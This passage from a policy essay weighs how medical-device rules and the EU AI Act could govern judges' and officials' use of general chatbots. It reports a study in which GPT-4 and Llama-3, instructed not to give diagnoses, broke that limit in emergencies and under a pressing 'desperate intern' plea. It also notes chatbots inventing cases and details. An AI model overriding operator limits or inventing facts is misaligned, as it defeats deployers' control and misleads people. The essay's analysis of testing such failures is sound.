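Finally, a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the product's name, whereas a stent stays the same piece of metal. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the UK, encountered this problem in AI Airlock, its testing programme for medical AI. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, the behaviour of a product built on a language model can change significantly because of the model alone. A judge who tested a consumer chatbot in spring therefore has little idea how well it will summarise a file in autumn.

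### Chatbots that give medical advice

Medical advice is the one field where general chatbots and device law already overlap. MHRA (2025) cites a survey in which just under one in ten people named chatbots as their most frequent source of health information. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026.

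American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, and most chatbots carry a disclaimer denying that intent. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep a model from producing such output. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3 that the models were decision support tools without FDA authorisation, and that they could support a clinician's judgment but must not give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency.

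The researchers then asked each model for advice on preventive care, followed by advice on an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose. They ran each of the five scenarios five times, so each model gave 25 answers to each kind of request. Both models kept to the rules on preventive care, although Llama-3 began to break them in four answers before replacing its text with an apology. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice in all 25 answers and Llama-3 in 13. Adding 48 examples of permitted and forbidden output, copied from FDA guidance, did not change those rates.

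The researchers also tried a plea from a "desperate intern" who didn't know what to do. GPT-4 then gave device-like advice in 80 percent of answers without the examples and 68 percent with them. Llama-3's share rose from 36 percent without them to 76 percent with them, so the examples didn't help there either.

Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, though their published examples include Llama-3 suggesting aspirin for an opioid overdose, which aspirin does not treat. Many people would want a model to break its instructions when someone's heart has stopped, so emergencies are a hard test of whether models follow instructions. The models also date from 2024, and current ones may follow such instructions better. Even so, a court that configures an assistant to summarise files and never suggest an outcome should test whether it complies when a judge presses it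 for one, because the instruction alone is weak evidence that it will.

None of those answers made GPT-4 a medical device, because a product's legal status depends on what its maker intends. The MHRA lists the same mismatch between intent and output among the risks of medical products built on language models. According to its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, a manufacturer's intent does not always determine the output, especially without suitable guardrails.

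### The regulators' current position

The FDA revised its guidance on this kind of software twice in January 2026. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software for health professionals falls outside device law if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces
- it works from medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines
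- it supports the professional's judgment without directing it
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations

Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. So does software for urgent decisions, because the professional using it is unlikely to have time to review anything.

The January revisions loosened the rules elsewhere. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that the 2022 version treated software offering a single recommendation as a device. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, described the policy more loosely, telling Fox Business that companies whose software is "simply providing information" can do so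 without FDA regulation. His description is hard to reconcile with the written rule on advice to patients.

In practice, the FDA doesn't oversee commercial chatbots, according to MedTech Dive. The US health department told the same outlet that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI. Yet in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that talks patients through insulin adjustments. Its maker calls it the first cleared software with a patient-facing language model. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a fixed algorithm works out the dose under the doctor's plan, and the language model only handles the conversation. The department presumably doesn't count a device as using generative AI if the generated text never sets the dose.

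The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2026, changes no policy. It lists unclear intended-use boundaries among the risks, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). One idea in it bears directly on Weissman and colleagues' result. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that makers might have to test whether a device stays within its scope under hostile prompts and in long conversations, and that a device that refuses too much would also fail. The FDA would also judge advice by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

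According to the MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), a model intended only for general purposes is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims. A model is likely to be one if someone develops, adapts or directs it toward medical purposes, or if its developer claims it can be used for them. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare in October 2026, so this position may change.

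### What the purpose test does with them

If a patient with diabetes asks ordinary ChatGPT whether to raise tonight's insulin dose, it may answer, though no device regulator has reviewed it for that use. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in the US, is explicitly meant to give health advice based on a user's medical records. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, reported in January that OpenAI was holding it back from the UK and EU until it had dealt with additional compliance measures. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the American version is an unregulated device and that the FDA should intervene. UpDoc has been through review, and its language model can't change the dose.

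The purpose test therefore works when a company states its product's purpose, as it did for ChatGPT Health in Europe before any patient there could use it. It is least effective for ordinary chatbots, which may give much the same answers. The American Medical Association wants regulators to consider what the technology does and close the loophole for companies that say their product isn't meant for medicine, according to *AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care*.

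Like American device law, the AI Act regulates by intended purpose, so it treats a product sold as "ChatGPT for Judges" differently from the ordinary version. The two differ on human review. The FDA's conditions can exempt software because a professional can review its reasoning, but a judge's review doesn't remove a drafting tool from the AI Act's high-risk category.

The FDA's rule on urgent decisions would transfer easily to courts and agencies. An official who must decide the same night whether to remove a child from home, or a judge hearing a bail application every ten minutes, has no time to check a chatbot's reasons. Any institution could ban chatbots for such decisions without determining the tool's intended purpose.

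### What courts and agencies could copy

Each of the main controls on off-label medicine has a plausible counterpart in public office, and some institutions already run part of one.

| In medicine | In a court or agency | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Patient registry | Register of uses, recording tool, task and check | Río Negro's declared use; Brazil's automatic log |
| Adverse-event reports | Confidential reports of errors and near misses | England's reports of data incidents |
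| Hospital committee | Approval of each tool for each task | England's steering group |
| Follow-up studies that the FDA can order | Study of any unapproved use that becomes common | England's pilots |
| Ban on promoting unapproved uses | Ban on selling general chatbots for deciding cases | High-risk duties in the AI Act, from December 2027 |

Incident reporting is the least expensive control, and courts could start it now. A form could ask which tool someone used, for what, what went wrong and who noticed. It would capture near misses, such as the American law clerk's test memo full of fake cases. The obstacle to reporting is fear of discipline. Judge Wingate disclosed his clerk's use of Perplexity only after a senator wrote to him. A reporting office would therefore have to keep its files separate from the disciplinary system, at least for people who promptly report their own mistakes.

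Reports from the companies can't replace this. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's health, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the Future of Life Institute. But a chatbot company will rarely find out that a judge relied on a wrong answer.

A register of chatbot use is feasible inside approved tools, which can log use automatically. On private phones it depends on users reporting honestly. It would also be less informative than the registry of heart stents, because a ruling has no outcome as clear as a death or a heart attack. Few litigants appeal, and an appeal court may reverse a judge for reasons unrelated to any chatbot. A court could use the register mainly to count uses and choose rulings to check.

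Several courts already have approval committees, which are worth having if they approve tasks as well as products. They can't stop a judge from using a private account, but they can remove the main reason to use one by supplying a decent tool. Agencies could also check their logs of staff web browsing for unapproved tools, as the Victorian child protection department eventually did.

#### A duty to study common uses

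Studying a common unapproved use would be the most valuable control, and it is easier for courts than for hospitals. A court can't order OpenAI to run a study, as the FDA can order a device maker to, but it can test the chatbot itself on closed case files. This poses no risk to any litigant, whereas doctors testing a stent have to put it in a patient.

The methods in the FDA's discussion paper would suit courts well. One is shadow deployment, in which a device runs on real cases but the people giving care don't see its output. A court could run an approved assistant on live files and show judges its summaries only after they had ruled. Another method uses actors as standardised patients. A court could similarly use a practice file with a crucial email on page 140 to test whether the summary includes it and, if not, whether a judge notices.

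When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician. A panel of judges could serve the same purpose for a disputed standard like the South Dakota rule in Posner and Saran's experiment. The comparison would show how often judges split where the model always picks one side.

Courts would have to repeat the tests. The UK's Airlock programme found that users may scrutinise a product less once it has been consistently accurate, so a pass in the first month is weak evidence about the second year. Courts would also need to retest when the model changes. UpDoc's maker got the FDA to agree in advance to a plan for changing its software, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. A court could require notice of model changes in its contract and rerun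 its practice files each time, but it can't do this for a judge's private account.

Testing after release shouldn't be an excuse for testing little beforehand. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that the agency has suggested this before and been reluctant to adopt it. Courts should be even more reluctant while they have no working system for reporting errors.

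A duty to study also needs a trigger, such as a survey showing that a tenth of judges use chatbots for some task nobody has assessed. Legal research may well meet that threshold in the US federal courts, even after excluding the judges in the Northwestern survey who used legal products rather than general-purpose chatbots. Few smaller courts could afford to build their own practice files, but they could share one set and publish the results.

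#### A ban on marketing

A marketing ban is the least promising of the five. In medicine it works because a maker can earn the right to advertise a use by proving that the device works for it. No American agency approves chatbots for judging, so a ban in the United States would be permanent, and a company could challenge it as a restriction on truthful speech. The EU's version is more sensible, because a company will be able to sell a tool for judges if it meets the high-risk duties. Either version would have little effect on informal use, because judges and officials in the known cases seem to have turned to chatbots without any sales pitch.

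### Whether accuracy is the right question

The comparison with medical devices may mislead in a more basic way, because medicine aims at outcomes. A stent succeeds if it keeps the artery open, no matter who chose it or why. A ruling has to be correct and also come from the judge whom the law appointed, and registering or testing a chatbot can't give it that authority. Even if a study showed that a stranger sentenced defendants more consistently than the judge, the stranger still couldn't sentence anyone. Worse, discussing chatbots in terms of evidence may encourage courts to accept judges delegating decisions to them once the error rate looks low enough.

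This defeats the argument that off-label medicine justifies a judge letting a chatbot decide a case, but it is a much weaker argument against applying medicine's controls to chatbots. Officials mostly report using chatbots for research, documents and correspondence, where accuracy and completeness matter a great deal. If a summary leaves out a tenant's email, the harm to the tenant is the same whether or not the judge kept full authority over the case.

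Whether a judge really made the decision is also partly a question of fact, which courts can test. In an experiment, they could show half the judges a chatbot's draft before the judges form a view, and show the other half the same draft afterwards. If the first group sided with the draft much more often, seeing it first would have changed some of their decisions, even if every judge in the group sincerely believed they had decided independently.

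## Can regulation by intended purpose govern general-purpose models?

Unlike a bile-duct stent, a general chatbot has no approved use, so a regulator must either decide who determines its purpose or regulate something other than purpose. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a company that markets its chatbot broadly is presumed to intend any use the marketing allows. Lawyers and scholars have also proposed placing duties on the court or agency that chooses the use, and regulating the model by its capabilities. Courts have mostly regulated the official's decision, whatever the tool. Regulating by purpose works tolerably well for products sold to courts, but none of these approaches reliably covers officials who use a chatbot through a private account.

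### A rule written for single-purpose software

Boine and Rolnick trace the AI Act's design to the software that worried policymakers in the late 2010s. One of their examples is COMPAS, which Northpointe sold to American public authorities. An officer entered a few facts about a defendant, such as age and number of previous arrests, and a statistical formula scored the defendant's risk of reoffending. Regulation by intended purpose suited software like this, because the seller had one use in mind and a regulator could compare the scores with what defendants later did.

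The European Commission set out its approach to regulating AI in a White Paper in February 2020. Four months later OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, but the Commission still built its April 2021 proposal around intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices shaped the outcome. EU lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models late in the process, after the release of ChatGPT made them aware of the gap.

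*ChatGPT and the AI Act* (Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2023) argued that the Act's risk categories handle generative AI badly because nobody can predict the context in which people will use it, and because they use it on an enormous scale. Unpredictable use is a problem because the Act classifies a system before anyone uses it. The scale of use means that one flaw can affect many more decisions. A flaw in COMPAS affected the places that bought it, but a flaw in ChatGPT's answers about tenancy law could affect every judge who asks about deposits.

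AI agents, which plan and carry out steps towards a goal with little supervision, make intended purpose even harder to determine. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each duty belongs to an identifiable party. If a judge asks an agent to prepare tomorrow's hearings, it might index the files, summarise them, find precedents and draft a ruling in each case. Under the Commission's examples, indexing is exempt and drafting reasons is high-risk, but the judge made one request and did not choose the steps.

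### Presuming that the company intends every use

The best argument for the Commission's presumption is that companies could otherwise avoid testing by being vague about what their products are for. If only stated uses counted, a company that sold a tool for judges would have to test it, while one that sold the same tool for "any task" would not. Yet the second company profits from selling the tool for every use and is the only party that can change it. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft as "much-needed clarity", since it was unsettled whether a company could avoid the high-risk category just by describing its product differently. Smith (2026) states the consequence in the title of a commentary, *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*.

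Businesses object on two grounds. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (2026) argues that the presumption makes intended purpose hard to distinguish from foreseeable misuse, which lies outside it. The Chamber wants sample wording, a checklist, and penalties only for deliberate misrepresentation, so that companies could rely on assessments they documented honestly. BSA (2026), a software industry association, warns of over-classification. Borak (2026) reports that other business groups fear the guidelines will put general-purpose AI in the high-risk category.

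The Act's wording partly supports each side. The European Commission's *Article 75* reproduces a procedure for general-purpose systems that deployers "can" use directly for at least one high-risk purpose and that appear to break the Act's requirements, so lawmakers expected some general-purpose systems to be subject to those requirements. But that article refers to what a system can do, while the definition of intended purpose refers to what its provider intends, which suggests that lawmakers knew the difference.

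Over-classification would also cause a practical problem, because a high-risk system's instructions must declare its level of accuracy. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that accuracy, robustness and consistency suit systems with easily specified tasks, such as recognising images in a labelled set. A chatbot company would struggle to give one accuracy figure for everything its product does.

The Commission could reply that the list of high-risk uses is closed, so the company has a finite number of uses to test. For courts, the company could publish how often its chatbot omits a decisive document from a summary. That would be more information than any court using a consumer chatbot has now.

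A company might instead avoid the duties by blocking high-risk uses, which could stop a tenant from asking about her own case. But Savova, a lawyer at Clifford Chance, told Bertuzzi that a market could emerge in which companies advertise which uses they allow as well as how well their products perform. A court could then choose a product whose maker accepted judicial use and the duties that come with it.

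That would be good for courts that buy tools, but it would do little about a judge who kept using a consumer version whose intended purpose excludes judging.

### Placing the duties on the institution

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the user of a general system defines its intended purpose by choosing its specific use, and may take on a provider's duties under Article 25 when that use is high-risk.

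Article 25's rule on changes of purpose is hard to combine with the Commission's presumption that broad marketing makes a chatbot high-risk. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the rule covers only a system that "has not been classified as high-risk". If a chatbot is already high-risk because of its marketing, a court can't become its provider by using it to draft rulings. For any one chatbot, the law can therefore hold the company responsible for every purpose or treat the court as having supplied a new one, but not both.

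*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) argues more fully for institutional duties and would allocate them by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The company that develops the model controls how it is trained, while the deployer controls who uses it, for which tasks, and whether anyone checks the output. The company can foresee flaws that appear everywhere, such as false statements, but a court is better placed to foresee that a missing email will decide a deposit case. Teichmann would therefore divide the duties along the supply chain, making the company responsible for the model and the deployer responsible for its use.

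The principle of control also accounts for models that companies release for anyone to download and run, which the Commission's presumption handles badly. A judge who runs one at home has no account with the developer, and the developer can neither see nor stop what the judge does with it. Teichmann notes that the Act relaxes some duties for freely released models because their makers have given up control, which leaves responsibility with whoever uses the models.

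The main objection to institutional duties is that a court doesn't control a judge's private account either. Supporters can answer that it controls much of what leads judges to open one, including their caseloads, their training and whether they have an approved tool. The law could require courts to look for unapproved use through surveys or web logs, and treat failure to provide an approved tool as a breach once a survey showed that many judges were using unapproved ones. This resembles the EU data protection rule that an employer can't escape liability by showing that an employee ignored instructions.

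Courts may also lack the skills to carry out these duties. Gardhouse and colleagues note that US software companies have sometimes shifted responsibility for managing risk onto users, which weakens protection when users lack practical control.

Article 25(4) of the Act helps somewhat by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its underlying model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts. A court that builds its own assistant could use them, but a judge who accepts a consumer chatbot's terms cannot negotiate.

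### Regulating the model by its capabilities

The argument for regulating models themselves is that many harms begin before anyone decides what a model will be used for. Gstrein and colleagues describe the European Parliament's hope that testing and documentation would address problems such as language bias early in development, whatever the final application. Gardhouse and colleagues add that some safeguards work better in the model than in each product built on it. For example, if a model doesn't reproduce sensitive training data, the companies that use it don't each have to build their own filter.

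The Act has had separate duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and they became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires every maker to:

- document how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the authorities on request
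- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Article 54 requires makers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Makers of freely released models are exempt from the first two duties in the list unless their model poses systemic risk.

Systemic risk is the risk of widespread harm, including harm to fundamental rights, that is specific to the most capable models. According to Teichmann, the Act's threshold for stricter duties is 10^25 calculations in training. Under *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the makers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The European Commission's *General-purpose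 AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists a duty to notify the Commission.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how makers can comply. It requires them to assess four risks and look for other systemic ones. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how a company should divide responsibility for these risks among its staff. Under the Code, some people own each risk, and others support and monitor the work, provide assurance or oversee the whole.

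None of the four named risks covers a judge who relies on a bad summary. A company could add the risk of courts depending on one model, since thousands of flawed rulings would affect fundamental rights on a large scale. But a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, and weaker models also invent cases and omit documents, often more frequently. The Cartagena judge used the free version of ChatGPT available in January 2023. Dependence on a single model might qualify more easily than these errors, because judges are most likely to defer to models that are nearly always right.

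The duty most useful to a court is the duty to tell those who build on a model about its limits. A court that built its own assistant on a model would be entitled to that information, but a judge who used the finished chatbot would not.

Critics of model rules usually object that a developer can't see the context. A summary that omits an email about damp is harmless to a student but serious for a tenant, yet the model may have produced the same text for both. Supporters can reply that a better model reaches every account, including private ones that courts never hear about. If a developer trains a model to flag uncertain answers, every judge who uses it benefits, whether or not the court has a policy. Articles 53 to 55 don't require this training, but a standard could include it.

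EU law also regulates online services by scale. On 31 August 2026 the EU added ChatGPT to its list of very large services under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms and search engines. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that the designation applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users and that OpenAI has four months to comply. OpenAI must assess and reduce risks involving illegal content, users' well-being and public security. According to Stan's *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026), the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that converses.

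That split could complicate supervision. National authorities normally supervise AI systems used in courts, but Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive power over systems that form part of a designated search engine, with no exception for justice. A judge's search for precedents could therefore fall under the AI Office, while a request in the same conversation to draft the reasons for the ruling fell under a national authority.

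### Regulating the decision and the official

The remaining approach starts from the principle that the affected person is owed a decision by the right official, who has checked the reasons. Colombia's Constitutional Court took this approach to the Cartagena ruling, and Giammalva Bonfigli's test for the Esquel ruling comes close to it.

Gardhouse and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the technical side, arguing that rules built around a particular model or system will probably miss risks that arise only when agents work in real settings. They also call for closer institutional monitoring, because occasional checks suit software that changes little from one check to the next. A rule that the judge must make the decision needs no amendment when courts move from chatbots to agents, because it applies regardless of the technology used.

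Rules about decisions also apply as soon as a new product appears. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the Cartagena ruling followed two months later. The Colombian court could apply the natural-judge guarantee to that ruling without waiting for anyone to classify the software.

A breach usually stays hidden unless the official discloses it or makes a visible mistake. Supporters can answer that a court needn't wait for a complaint and could select rulings at random and compare each with the file, or ask the judge to explain the main findings without notes. But a judge might see this as an attack on judicial independence, so other judges would have to do the checking, and they are short of time too.

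Reviewers also see one decision at a time, so they can miss a doubtful interpretation that one chatbot has given to many caseworkers. Model testing is better at finding that kind of error.

### Three cases under four approaches

The AI Act did not cover the officials in Cartagena, Esquel or Chicago. It applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever the company is based (Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but it does not regulate an Argentine judge ruling on an Argentine case. Suppose the same events happened in an EU country after December 2027, that each official used an ordinary consumer account, and that each approach worked as its supporters intend.

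| Approach | Required beforehand | Cartagena, afterwards | Esquel, afterwards | Agents' reports, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presume every purpose | Company tests the chatbot for listed uses or consistently excludes them | Authority could demand the test results | Little, since nobody established which chatbot it was | Action against the company, though the reports aren't a listed use |
| Duties on the institution | Court or agency assesses tools, approves tasks and trains staff | Court answers for having no rules | Court answers for a vague policy | Agency answers for its policy and the reports |
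| Rules for the model | Documentation, and tests for systemic risk | Error too small to be systemic | No company to question | Test records, if anyone had tested for invented detail |
| Rules for the decision | Official reasons personally and checks the output | Review of the ruling | Annulment or discipline, if anyone can prove delegation | Reports lose credibility; possible discipline |

#### Cartagena

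Rules about the decision worked well in Cartagena, because the judge had copied the whole exchange into his ruling.

The Commission's presumption might have prevented the error, because OpenAI would have had to test ChatGPT for legal work or exclude that use before launch. But even a careful test of its legal accuracy might have missed the error, since the company would probably not have tested it on every country's rules on therapy fees.

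Institutional duties would have helped only if they banned unapproved tools by default. No court could have assessed a product that was two months old, and a judge who saw no rule against it could reasonably have thought it was allowed.

#### Esquel

Nobody could find out what Judge Richeri had asked the chatbot, so the useful duty here is the AI Act's requirement that deployers keep logs for six months. Under that rule, a log would still have existed when the appeal chamber annulled the conviction.

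But the log might not have settled much. The Act requires a record of events but doesn't clearly require the text of each prompt. If the judge used a private account, he might count as the deployer and would then be keeping the evidence about himself. Chubut's high court would also have treated his choice of software as part of secret deliberation.

Of the four approaches, institutional duties come closest to a remedy. Chubut had a directive, but it named no platforms. If the court had supplied an assistant that saved its conversations, and Richeri had used it, the disciplinary inquiry could have started by examining the prompt. Rules about the decision failed in this case because the two courts disagreed about who had to prove what.

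#### The immigration agents' reports

Even if the European Commission's presumption made the whole chatbot high-risk, its maker would have to test it only for the listed uses, which don't include use-of-force reports. The Commission reviews the list every year and may add uses under conditions set by the Act. Police reports would be a sensible addition.

Enforcement against the company would be slow. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the AI Office would normally be in charge, with the powers of a national market surveillance authority. A national authority that suspected a breach could ask the AI Office to investigate, but might wait four months to hear whether it would.

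Rules for models could help more here than in the other two cases. Given a sentence and some pictures, a chatbot could ask what the agent saw instead of filling in the missing details. Sadi and colleagues found that models usually answered incomplete questions without asking for more information, so developers can foresee the problem. A fix in the model would reach every officer who uses it, on any account, but the Act doesn't currently require such a fix.

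Rules about the decision worked in Chicago because Judge Ellis could compare the reports with the footage. Nobody can check an officer's report of what happened off camera this way, or a judge's summary of testimony in a court that doesn't record it.

### What the choice depends on

The Commission's presumption depends on whether companies can recognise official use. If they can, they can enforce an exclusion as well as state it in their terms of service. A request for a use-of-force report is easy to recognise, but companies usually have to rely on users to say whether a legal question comes from a judge.

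Judges are a small share of chatbot users, so a filter meant to stop them could mostly block other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges deciding live cases write 1,000 of every million legal conversations, and that a filter recognises 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the rest. It would stop 900 conversations by judges and 19,980 by other people, so about 96 percent of the blocked conversations would come from students, lawyers, tenants and others. A warning that the product isn't tested for court decisions would annoy these people without stopping them, but it would probably have less effect than a block, as the label warnings on bile-duct stents suggest.

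A company could measure the filter's error rate by asking volunteers to play judges and litigants. It would also have to scan conversations for signs of official work, even though courts are trying to keep the company away from their files.

Institutional duties depend on whether courts and agencies can supply a tool that people prefer to the chatbots on their phones. Some respondents to the Northwestern survey had no approved tool. Where a court does provide one, it may be less capable than the models judges can use at home, because approval takes time. England's approved tools lack web access, which gives judges a reason to look for recent cases elsewhere.

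An agency could test this by using its web logs to count visits to consumer chatbots before and after it introduced an approved one. If the visits nearly stopped, duties on institutions would cover most informal use without anyone inspecting private phones. If they continued, the agency would need to ask what the approved tool lacked. The figures would still miss use on phones, as they did in Victoria.

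Rules about the decision rely on affected people being able to learn that an official used a chatbot. The Act's duty to inform people about high-risk systems would help where a court supplies the tool, but if a judge uses a private account, that duty might fall on the same judge who kept the use quiet. Río Negro's declarations are a hopeful sign, though the court can't tell how many uses went undeclared.

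A court with an approved tool could check how honestly judges disclose their use of it by comparing its logs with their rulings. If the rulings disclosed nearly every logged use, the court could rely on parties to raise most objections themselves. If many uses were missing, the court would have to check a sample of rulings itself. Comparing each sampled ruling with its case file would reveal an omitted email, whether a chatbot or a clerk had left it out.
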